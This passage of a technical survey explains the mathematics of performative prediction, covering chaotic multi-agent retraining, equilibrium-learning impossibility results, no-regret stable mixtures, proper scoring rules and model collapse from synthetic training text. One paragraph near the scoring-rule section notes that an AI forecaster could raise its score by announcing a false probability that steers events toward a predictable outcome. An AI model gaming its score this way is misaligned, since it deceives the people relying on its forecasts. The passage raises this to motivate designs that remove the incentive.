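| Total influence L | Deviation multiplied each round by | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | fast convergence |
| 8 | −0.89 | slow, damped swings |
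| 10 | −1.31 | two-cycle between about 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 14 | −2.15 | chaos |

The first three rows follow from the update rule, and the last is the chaotic case that Piliouras and Yu simulated for 100 rounds. The two-cycle appears when L reaches about 8.5 and becomes unstable at about 12. If each agent has an influence of 1, eight agents converge, but adding a ninth makes them cycle.

In the chaotic case, starting at 0.2 gives 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472 and 0.965. Starting at 0.201 gives values within 0.01 of this sequence for eight rounds, but by round 19 one sequence is at 0.30 and the other at 0.56. The chaos persisted when Piliouras and Yu replaced the exact slopes with noisy estimates from samples. Reducing the step size to 0.01 while keeping L at 14 removes the chaos, and starting at 0.2 then gives 0.528, 0.652, 0.684, 0.694, 0.698 and 0.699.

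Even in the chaotic case, the weights average 0.7 in the long run. The total change in the log-odds is −α times the sum of all deviations from 0.7, and the log-odds stay within fixed limits, so the average deviation approaches zero. Deviations in either direction raise the loss, so their effects on it don't cancel. Over the first twelve rounds, the loss is about 35% higher than at the stable point.

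Piliouras and Yu prove a general theorem that, for any fixed step size, the dynamics are Li–Yorke chaotic whenever total influence is above some level. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two sequences repeatedly come arbitrarily close and repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. The proof finds a sequence that first moves up from its start but is below it after three rounds. By a known theorem, this implies a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke showed in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with such a cycle is chaotic in this sense and has cycles of every length.

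The theorem covers agents with a common step size and two features that are only moderately correlated. Its proof also requires the features to have different variances. The chaotic set consists of starts in which all agents are identical, so the group behaves like one agent with influence L. A single predictor with enough influence is also chaotic. In the simulated setting, agents with different starts come to agree because the gap between two agents' log-odds shrinks every round, by up to a quarter when η is 0.05, but their common forecast remains chaotic.

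Li–Yorke chaos can occur even if almost all starting points lead to an ordinary cycle, because the uncountable set it requires can have zero probability under a random start. Piliouras and Yu conclude that small disturbances grow exponentially. Their simulation looks consistent with this, but the theorem does not prove it.

They also describe chaos as inevitable once there are enough agents, however cautious each one is. That holds only if every new agent adds influence and nobody adjusts the step size. Ten funds that split one fund's capital have the same total influence as that one fund. In the simulated market, agents who keep η below about 0.48/(1 + L) still converge if they start nearby, though each would have to know the group's total influence to choose such a step.

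### When several trainers retrain at once

Agents often train on different data. Ride-hailing firms, for instance, each see their own customers, but a price cut by one firm changes demand for all of them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem on weak feedback to this setting. Each player has its own distribution map, which depends on everyone's predictors, and all players retrain simultaneously. A set of predictors is a stable equilibrium if each is the best response to the data they induce together.

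Let εᵢ be the most that player i's data can move per unit change in the players' combined parameters, and let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ be the player's feedback ratio. If each player's loss depends only on its own predictor and data, retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium whenever

ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ² < 1.

The proof is the same as the earlier one, but with the players' parameters joined into one vector, so the squared movements of their best responses add up to the squared movement of the whole vector. With n equal players, each ratio has to be below 1/√n, which is one third for nine players.

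Narang and colleagues' proof for exact gradient steps requires the combined ratio to be below 0.29 because of the particular step size it uses. For noisy gradient steps, they prove progress towards the equilibrium, up to a noise term, for every ratio below 1.

The condition does not account for which players affect which others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, October 2026) replaces it with a condition on a matrix Γ. The entry in row i and column j is an upper limit on how far player i's best response moves when player j's predictor changes by one unit. If the vector d lists the distances between two versions of each player's predictor, one round of retraining leaves distances of at most Γd. Retraining therefore converges if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Because the entries of Γ are upper limits rather than the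 exact coefficients in an affine loop's feedback matrix, the result also covers nonlinear responses, provided the losses are strongly convex and the parameters have no bounds.

The spectral radius can show that retraining converges even when the predictors don't meet Narang and colleagues' condition. Suppose ten navigation apps forecast the same travel time, but only one has enough users to influence it, with a coefficient of 0.9. Each app's data respond to that one forecast, so every ρᵢ is 0.9 and the square root of their summed squares is 2.85, far above the condition's limit. The spectral radius is 0.9, so retraining converges.

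Γ contains only magnitudes, so it doesn't show whether feedback is self-negating or self-fulfilling. The hedge funds with L = 14 have a spectral radius of 14 under full retraining of a single forecast, but they reach a stable point if the steps are small.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove a negative result above the threshold, but it is much narrower than their positive one. They construct a world with a spectral radius of 1 + s and a hidden signal of either Δ or −Δ, and add noise with a variance of 8Δ²/s. No learner can reliably tell the two signals apart in the first 1/(2s) rounds, so every learner's total excess loss grows linearly over that period. If s is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation 28 times the size of the signal, and the proof covers 50 rounds. Learning is hard in this world mainly because the learner has too little information, and they acknowledge that other worlds above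 the threshold may be learnable.

Real trainers have finite samples, so their predictors have sampling error. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) showed that under Narang and colleagues' condition, this error is approximately normal in large samples. A player can use this to put a confidence interval around its predictor.

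### Customers who change lenders

All these conditions require the data to change gradually. When people choose between services, a small change in one service's rule can send a whole group elsewhere. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies services, such as digital lenders, that have data only on their own users.

Suppose a borrower who will default can apply to two lenders. The first approves the loan, records the default and learns to refuse the borrower, who then moves to the second lender, where the same thing happens. Meanwhile, the first lender has retrained its model only on its latest customers, who no longer include this borrower, so it may approve the borrower again. The two lenders can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

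Services can stop cycling if they train on a mixture of present and past data. Shekhtman and Dean proved that, for certain losses, services that do this end up classifying all their users correctly. Anyone a correct classifier would refuse leaves the system. The proof assumes that some permitted classifier makes no errors, so old data never conflict with new data. If borrowers' behaviour varies, a lender would still have to decide how much weight to give an old default.

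### Learners who do not know each other's aims

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no rule in a wide class of uncoupled learning rules reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Competing firms that retrain their own models normally follow such rules.

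One of their two proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players in a circle each choose between two moves, and each wants to choose a different move from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player plays each move with probability 1/2.

1. Change the third player's payoffs slightly. The equilibrium then has the first player using one move with a probability y slightly different from 1/2, while the others stay at 1/2.
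2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave the first player at rest there.
3. The first player does not know the third player's payoffs. With everyone's strategies at the same values, the first player must therefore also be at rest in the original game.
4. This holds for every y near 1/2, so in the original game the first player's own small deviation produces no force that corrects it. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two.
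5. The matrix that describes small deviations therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, which is what reliable convergence requires.

The theorem assumes that play changes smoothly and deterministically in continuous time and depends only on the current state. Small deviations from the equilibrium must die out exponentially, and the rule must work for all games close to the one in the proof, even though each of those games has a single equilibrium.

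Hart and Mas-Colell's other example is effectively a forecasting problem. Each of two players chooses a pair of numbers and loses the squared distance between that pair and a target determined by the other player's choice. The target is twice the other player's choice when that choice is small. Neither player affects its own target, so a Nash equilibrium is the same as a stable pair of predictors. The feedback strength is 2, which exceeds the limit for retraining to converge.

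The result does not contradict Piliouras and Yu, because a rule can succeed on a special family of games. If all players lower a common potential, or if their interests are exactly opposed, each player can infer something about the others' payoffs from their own. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can also reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, whenever one exists. For example, each player could repeat their move if nobody has changed moves in the last two rounds and theirs was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Play then settles only at an equilibrium, but finding one may take very long with many players.

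### A game that no continuous rule fits

Milionis and colleagues remove the limit on information, so a rule can use every player's payoffs. They consider all continuous, deterministic, memoryless rules, in continuous time or in rounds. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. An equilibrium where play rests is chain recurrent, and so is every point on a cycle. The researchers prove that for some games, none of these rules has a set of chain recurrent points that exactly matches the set of Nash equilibria.

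Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule of the desired kind existed, it would carry the entire space of strategies into a thin ring around that loop. A continuous flow cannot do this, because the ring has a hole that the space lacks, so there must be chain recurrent points other than the equilibria.

Milionis and colleagues summarise this as showing that in some games every rule fails to converge to an equilibrium, but they prove something weaker. For example, a rule can move play straight towards one chosen equilibrium and slow it to a halt at any equilibrium on the way, so that every start leads to an equilibrium. This rule still fails the test, because small nudges can push play off the loop, let it travel to the chosen equilibrium, and then move it back around the loop to where it began.

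If a game is nondegenerate, which excludes continuous loops of equilibria, a rule of this kind passes the test. But the rule requires knowing an equilibrium in advance, and finding one is PPAD-complete in two-player games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria, in which players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies, and for these it covers a range of games around the example.

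*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes describing a game by the chain recurrent points of a learning rule instead of by its equilibria. This accommodates cycles and chaos but can be very imprecise. For the replicator dynamic in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, every mixture of the three moves is chain recurrent.

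## Mixtures that are stable while the predictors keep moving

Under several of the learning rules above, the averages settle while the predictors keep cycling. Farina and Perdomo found a general version of this for retraining. If the trainer's method keeps regret low, choosing at random among all the predictors it has produced gives a stable mixture, however people respond to predictions.

### Regret

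Regret is the trainer's total loss minus that of the best single predictor, chosen after seeing all the data. Suppose an app forecasts the probability of a traffic jam on four days and is scored by squared loss.

| Day | Forecast | Jam? | Loss | Loss of a fixed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.0625 |
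| Total | | | 1.54 | 0.75 |

Jams occurred on three of the four days, so 0.75 is the best fixed forecast. The regret is 0.79, or about 0.2 a day. Regret can be negative, because a forecaster who changes forecasts at the right times can beat every fixed forecast.

A method has low regret if its average regret per round tends to zero no matter what data it receives. Researchers usually call this "no regret", although total regret may keep growing.

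### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a low-regret method has produced the predictors θ₁ to θ_T. The deployer draws one of them uniformly at random, and people respond to the one drawn. The mixture's stability gap is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any fixed predictor would have on the data the mixture induces. Farina and Perdomo proved that this gap is at most the average regret, Regret_T/T, in expectation over the data.

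The theorem holds for any distribution map, even if the data jump at a cutoff and whatever the size of the feedback ratio ρ. This is consistent with the result that finding a single stable predictor is PPAD-complete, because a stable mixture need not contain such a predictor.

The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed predictor θ′.

1. In round t the trainer deploys θ_t and sees a data point z_t drawn from D(θ_t). Call ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′) the observed excess loss. The expected excess loss is its average over all the data points that D(θ_t) might have produced.
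2. The mixture uses each predictor equally often, so its disadvantage against θ′ is the average of the T expected excess losses.
3. The trainer chose θ_t before seeing z_t. Given everything that happened up to that choice, the observed excess therefore equals the expected excess on average. The differences between the two are like the winnings from a series of fair bets, where the stakes may depend on earlier results. Mathematicians call this a martingale difference sequence, and its expected sum is zero.
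4. The observed excess losses add up to at most Regret_T, by the definition of regret. Dividing by T gives the bound.

The proof never uses how the data depend on θ. It does need a method whose regret stays low against an opponent who sees each predictor before choosing the data, because a population that reacts to predictions can behave like such an opponent. Standard methods from online learning already have this guarantee. (The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and that the method itself makes no random choices.)

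For a single run rather than the average over runs, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as 1/√T. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether a faster rate is possible there.

### How fast the gap closes

Let g be the steepest slope of the loss, w the greatest distance between two permitted predictors, and γ the strong convexity.

| Loss | Method | Gap after T rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| convex | gradient steps of size w/(g√t) | 1.5gw/√T |
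| strongly convex | gradient steps of size 1/(γt), or pooled retraining | g²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |

For a single forecast between 0 and 1 under squared loss, g = 2, w = 1 and γ = 2. The first bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 90,000 rounds, and the second after about 760. In a linear model with many features, neither squared loss nor log loss is strongly convex at each data point. The online Newton step method still achieves a rate of ln T/T times the number of parameters for both losses.

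Pooled retraining is the follow-the-leader algorithm, the counterpart of fictitious play. A short argument shows why its regret is low when the loss is strongly convex:

1. A trainer who could add today's data point to the pool before choosing today's predictor would have no regret at all. The real trainer's regret is therefore at most the total loss caused by being one data point late.
2. After t rounds, the pooled loss curves at least as sharply as tγ. One new data point tilts it by at most g, so the leader moves by at most g/(γt).
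3. Being late therefore costs at most g²/(γt) in round t, and these costs add up to about (g²/γ) ln T. A sharper argument halves this.

The second step fails without curvature. In the earlier world, the outcome y is εθ and the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1. If the trainer breaks ties by choosing 1, pooled retraining that starts from 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. It loses βε every round, while a fixed predictor of 0 would lose nothing, so its regret grows in proportion to time and the mixture is not stable. Gradient steps of shrinking size do converge to 0 in this world.

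### Pooled retraining in the threshold world

In the threshold world, the earlier cutoff example with no stable forecast, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Under squared loss, the pooled forecast is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 1, it changes as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
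| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best fixed forecast in hindsight is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25 per round. The trainer's average loss is 0.485 after eight rounds, 0.275 after 100 and 0.2504 after 10,000. Total regret over those 10,000 rounds is about 3.7, below the general bound of 10.2.

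The optimal forecast, 1/2, has a loss equal to the limit of 1/4, so the stable mixture is also close to optimal in this world, though this is not true in general.

Plain retraining, which alternates between 1 and 0, has a loss of 1 every round. Its outcomes are also half zeros and half ones, so a fixed forecast of 1/2 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The mixture of its forecasts therefore has a stability gap of 0.75, no matter how long retraining continues.

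The pooled mixture's gap shrinks towards zero, but no mixture has a gap of exactly zero. On any data from this world, a fixed forecast of 1/2 loses exactly 1/4, and a mixture can match that only if its forecast is always 1/2. But then every outcome is 0, so a fixed forecast of 0 would have lost nothing. In their later paper, Farina and Perdomo use a similar world that jumps at zero to prove that exact stability can be impossible in this way.

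### Why such mixtures exist, and when they do not

That later paper also gives an existence proof that involves no learning. It considers a contest in which one side picks a mixture and the other picks a fixed rival to beat it on the data the mixture induces. If the rival is chosen first, the mixture can put all its weight on that predictor, which makes the gap between their losses zero. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of the choices doesn't change the contest's value. Some mixture therefore keeps the gap arbitrarily close to zero against every rival at once.

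The theorem fails without a convex loss. Suppose the outcome always equals the forecast, between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so a correct forecast gets the highest possible loss. Every mixture then has a loss of 1. At least one of the fixed forecasts 0 and 1 would have had a loss of at most 3/4 on the same outcomes, so every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4, and no method has low regret for this loss. The theorem places no restriction on the world, but it gives no guarantee for a neural network whose loss is not convex in its parameters.

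The number of deployments is a second practical limit. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With gw = 1, the bound for convex losses requires 2.25 million deployments to reach a gap of 0.001. Their later method needs roughly d·ln(1/δ) deployments for d parameters and a gap of δ. For ten parameters and the same gap of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

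The method deploys a predictor, estimates the slope of the loss on the resulting data, and discards the half of the remaining predictors that lie uphill. Once the remaining region is tiny, for every rival there is at least one deployed predictor that it doesn't beat by more than a small margin. The trainer then computes how much weight to give each deployed predictor so that no rival beats the mixture, which requires no further deployments. Each deployment needs a number of data points that grows as 1/δ² (or 1/δ for strongly convex losses), so the method uses fewer deployments but collects more data for each. Farina and Perdomo proved a nearly matching lower bound on the number of deployments, so no method can do much better for small gaps.

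### When one predictor can replace the mixture

Using the mean of the mixture to avoid randomising can fail, as it does in the credit loop with a = −0.2 and b = 1.5. A bank that forecasts 0 half the time and 1 half the time is right every time, because nobody defaults after a forecast of 0 and everybody defaults after a forecast of 1. No fixed forecast does as well on those data. But the mean forecast of 0.5 leads to a default rate of 0.55, and retraining moves the forecast further away from 0.5.

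When ρ is at most 1, a mixture's mean is stable if the mixture passes a stricter test that replaces each loss with its tangent at the deployed predictor. The mixtures from the method with few deployments pass this test. If ρ is below 1, they also concentrate around the unique stable predictor as the gap shrinks, so the randomness can be dropped with no disadvantage.

The ordinary definition of a stable mixture is too weak to rule out mixtures that usually give unstable forecasts. In an example from Farina and Perdomo, the outcome is two thirds of the forecast, and the mixture forecasts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Its average squared loss is 1/12. The best fixed forecast on the same data, 1/2, has the same loss, so the mixture is exactly stable. But the only stable forecast is 0. A forecast of 1 is wrong by a third, and forecasting the mixture's mean, 0.75, leads to an outcome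 of 0.5. The mixture matches the best fixed forecast because the outcome partly follows the forecast, which gives a forecast that moves an advantage over one that stays put.

### Several trainers, and worlds with memory

The same proof covers several trainers whose predictors affect one another's data. If each trainer uses a low-regret method, the mixture over their joint history is stable for all of them, regardless of how many there are or how strong their influence is. Narang and colleagues' guarantee required the combined feedback ratio to be below 1. The new guarantee is weaker in that the trainers must all draw the same past round. If each drew a round separately, they could produce combinations of predictors that never occurred in the history.

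When the data depend on the whole history of predictors, the proof still shows that no fixed predictor would have had a much lower loss on the data that arrived. But it doesn't cover drawing old predictors at random later, because the data may have changed by then.

A single fixed predictor may also be easy to beat when the world drifts. Lee and Zrnic compare against each round's stable or optimal predictor, which is harder to beat, but their bounds assume convex losses and limited sensitivity.

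### Low regret and accurate forecasts

A forecaster can have low regret and still be wrong every time. In the threshold world, for example, the pooled forecasts approach 1/2 while the outcomes are always 0 or 1. Ruling this out requires measuring regret against a stronger benchmark.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who may change the forecast every round. The expert knows each published forecast p and the probabilities f(p) that follow from it, but not the outcome. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expert does best by reporting f(p).

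They proved that regret against this expert is low if and only if the average forecast error, the distance between p and f(p), tends to zero. Treutlein and Hudson had earlier stated the result for yes-or-no events. The proof rests on continuity. If f and the expected scores vary continuously with the forecast, then any error above a given size costs at least some fixed amount, so a forecaster who keeps making such errors builds up regret in proportion to time. Conversely, small errors cost little. (Scores must also have bounded variance, which the log score satisfies if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1.)

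Under squared loss, the expert's expected advantage is the squared forecast error. In the threshold world, every forecast is off by at least 1/2, so any method's regret against the expert is at least 1/4 per round.

Low regret of this kind still does not make the forecasts settle. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts a bank run with probability p, and the run then happens with probability

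f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A newspaper that announced 0.1 on some days and 0.9 on others would have no forecast error and no regret against the expert. Plain retraining would not alternate like this, because it converges to either 0.1 or 0.9. If the forecasts converge, low regret ensures that their limit is correct.

### Predictors that never settle

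With two forecasts, pooled retraining can keep moving forever and still have low regret. Measure both from a baseline and let the outcomes be

y₁ = θ₁ − θ₂, y₂ = θ₁ + θ₂.

The only stable predictor is (0, 0). A trainer who starts at (1, 0) moves to (1, 1), then to (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 1.67), and eventually circles the stable predictor at a distance of about 1.92. The circling slows because each new data point counts for less in the pool, and the predictor reaches the opposite side of the circle each time the number of rounds grows 23-fold. The forecasts stay wrong by about 1.92 in total distance, but no fixed pair would have done noticeably better on the data so far, so average regret tends to zero and the mixture is stable.

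The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to a deployer who keeps the old predictors and draws among them, not to one who uses only the newest. In this example, retraining on the latest data alone would move the newest predictor by 1.92.

Drawing forecasts at random can be unfair, because identical people may be treated differently. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose forecast is below 1/2, and that help decides whether the pupil graduates. In a nearly stable mixture, about half of a group of identical pupils would get a forecast just below 1/2 and the rest a forecast of 1/2. The first half would get help and graduate, and the others would not. The department would have no reason to retrain, but it could not justify the difference to any pupil who was not helped.

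### What hindsight leaves out

Regret is calculated by scoring rival forecasts on outcomes that they did not influence. In the threshold world, a forecaster who always announces 1/2 has the lowest attainable loss, 1/4 per round. Every outcome is then 0, and a forecast of 0 would have zero loss on those outcomes, so the forecaster's regret is 1/4 per round. But if the forecaster had announced 0, the outcome would have been 1 and the loss four times as large.

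Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use a definition of regret that corrects for this by scoring each alternative predictor on the data that would have arisen if it had been deployed. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a forecaster whose predictions converge has low regret in this sense only if they converge to an optimal prediction. To use this definition, the trainer has to find out how people would respond to predictors that nobody has deployed, whereas ordinary regret requires only the data that arrived.

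Treutlein and Hudson see holding the data fixed as an advantage. If their AI system's score counted its influence on events, the system could improve its score by announcing a false probability that pushes events towards a more predictable outcome. A system trained to have low regret against their expert gains nothing from this, although its forecasts still affect which outcome occurs.

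## Language models retrained on text that models wrote

In the loops described so far, a predictor changes the data by changing what people do. A language model can also supply its successor's data directly, because people publish its output online and developers collect training text from the web. Whether successive models stay close to human writing depends mostly on how much human text enters the loop and on who selects the models' outputs.

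### A trained model copies its data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the preceding text. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose "a cup of" is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and by "coffee" otherwise. A model that gives "tea" probability p has expected loss −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The loss is lowest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The best model therefore matches the distribution of its data, and the same is true for any number of possible next tokens.

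Hardt uses this fact to solve the loop. Let P* be the distribution of human text and P_t that of the model in round t. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the latest model and the rest is new human text, retraining gives

P_next = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t.

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ. This is the loop θ_next = a + bθ again, with λ as the feedback coefficient and human text as the stable signal. λ is a share, so it cannot exceed 1 and the loop cannot diverge. The limit is P* itself instead of a multiple of it.

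For example, suppose that people use a certain word in 10% of the places where it would fit, and the first model uses it in 2%. With λ = 0.9, the next three models use it in 2.8%, 3.5% and 4.2% of those places. The gap between the models and people takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, compared with 4 rounds when λ = 0.5.

The share of human text can also vary from round to round, in which case the gap after t rounds is the initial gap multiplied by all the λs so far. Hardt proves that the gap shrinks to zero exactly when the human shares add up to infinity or some round uses only human text. With human shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite and the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the gap shrinks toward half its initial size, even though every round includes some human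 text.

### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw text away. If each round adds human and model text to a growing pool, the first model's errors stay in every later training set. Hardt shows that when a fraction h of each addition is human, the gap falls only as t^(−h). The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the gap to a tenth when the initial pool is the same size as one round's additions.

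| Human share of new text | Train on new text only | Train on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 10% | 22 | about 15 billion |

This is a reason to discard old data only when the initial pool is already distorted. If that pool is human text, the gap is zero from the start, and adding text from a model that matches the pool leaves the distribution unchanged.

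Models also learn from one another's output, which is the subject of *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*. In Hardt's formula, P_t then becomes an average over several models. The largest gap among them still shrinks by at least a factor of λ each round. Without human text, models that all learn from each other can converge to a blend of their starting distributions.

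### Why self-training loses rare outputs

If λ = 1, the formula gives P_next = P_t, so the model never changes. Every language model is a stable predictor in this loop, even one that writes gibberish, because no other model has a lower loss on its text.

In practice, the next model is trained on only a finite sample. An output with probability x is missing from n samples with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. For example, a phrase that the model uses once in a thousand samples on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of a thousand. If it is absent, a successor that exactly copies the sample will never produce it.

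Suppose a model gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each successor copies the frequencies in ten samples from its predecessor. C has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of disappearing in the first round and a 51% chance of disappearing by the second. In one possible run, the counts of A, B and C go from 6, 3 and 1 to 7, 3 and 0, then to 8, 2 and 0, and finally to 10, 0 and 0.

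Each round of retraining multiplies the chance that two answers differ by 1 − 1/n, on average. Two answers from the new model copy the same sample with probability 1/n, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ as often as two answers from the old model would. Here the chance that two answers differ starts at 54% and falls to 19% after ten rounds and 7% after twenty.

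In each run, only one answer survives in the end. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that an answer's chance of surviving equals its initial probability, so C wins in 10% of runs. Averaged over many runs, however, the shares never change, as the formula for λ = 1 predicts.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) that a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples shrinks to a point at a geometric rate. Larger samples slow the shrinking. In one dimension, halving the curve's expected width takes about 275 rounds with 100 samples per round and about 28,000 with 10,000.

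New human text makes the loss temporary, because a phrase that drops out can return with the next batch. If each round has 10,000 samples and 90% of them are synthetic, the share of a phrase that people use 1% of the time typically stays within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%.

Real language models do not copy sample frequencies exactly. They give every output a nonzero probability and generalise from similar text, so a lost phrase could return. But Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error: a model too limited to represent its data, and a training procedure that misses the best fit. Both can add mistakes that were not in the human text.

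### Collapse in small models

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model wrote the next 64, and these continuations became the next generation's training set. They measured the model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34.

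Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations when retraining used no original text. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the models degraded only slightly. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The fifth generation, asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

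The design exaggerates one cause of collapse. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Each dataset was therefore less varied than the distribution of the model that generated it, and this loss of variety would occur even with unlimited samples.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether the damage came from training on synthetic text or from discarding the original. They trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out stories.

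| Model | First round | Fourth round, data replaced | Fourth round, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth round of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.91, so its perplexity had roughly tripled, from 6 to 18. When the models generated text with more weight on likely tokens, the loss reached 9.85.

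The improvement with accumulated data is partly due to longer training, because the fourth dataset was four times as large and the models went through it once. A control separated the two effects. When GPT-2 trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, its loss still rose, to 2.18. So the original stories did matter. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those too, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

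Accumulation worked less well for images. A model of human faces still got slowly worse and generated fewer details such as glasses, but it didn't end up generating the same face every time, as it did with replacement.

### Why accumulation bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model trained on its predecessor's noisy outputs. The first model has an expected squared error of v.

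1. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds new, independent noise. The squared error grows by v each time and reaches nv after n rounds.
2. If the data accumulate, the kth batch is only one of k in the pool, so its noise enters with a weight of 1/k and adds v/k² to the squared error.
3. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. The error therefore stays below 1.65v, however many rounds follow.

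If the whole dataset is synthetic but grows by one batch per round, the kth round adds v/k to the error, so the error grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the error is 100v with replacement, 5.2v with growing synthetic datasets and 1.63v with accumulation.

The error stays bounded even though the share of real data in the pool keeps falling towards zero. Hardt's slow rate instead describes how quickly new human text corrects a bad start, so accumulation can be good at preserving a good start even though it is poor at repairing a bad one.

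### How much human data is enough

Hardt's formula assumes that a model can match any distribution exactly. Bertrand and colleagues analysed models without this ability and proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good and there is enough real data. In their experiments, image models retrained only on their own pictures of faces got worse, while retraining on an equal mix of real and synthetic pictures gave about the same quality as using real pictures alone.

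Their proof covered loops with up to a third synthetic data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended it to larger shares. Let r be the ratio of synthetic to real data, and let u measure how badly the best possible model fits the data, with u = 0 for a perfect fit. Near that best model, each round multiplies the gap by roughly

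r(1 + u) / (1 + r(1 − u)).

When u = 0, this equals r/(1 + r), the synthetic share, as in Hardt's formula. When u = 0.1, it is below 1 only if r is below 5, so the guarantee holds for synthetic shares of up to 83%. A model that fits poorly needs more real data because its own samples reinforce its misfit.

In more recent theoretical work, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a larger requirement for human text than earlier work had implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, and that larger models can make this worse.

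Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean an error that keeps rising over the rounds, whereas the 0.1% result concerns an error that stops falling as the dataset grows, so the two findings need not conflict. If a thousandth of the data comes from a distorted model, the best fit has a thousandth of that distortion, and a larger dataset with the same mixture cannot remove it. A developer with little data would not notice this minimum error, but one who relies on ever larger datasets would eventually reach it.

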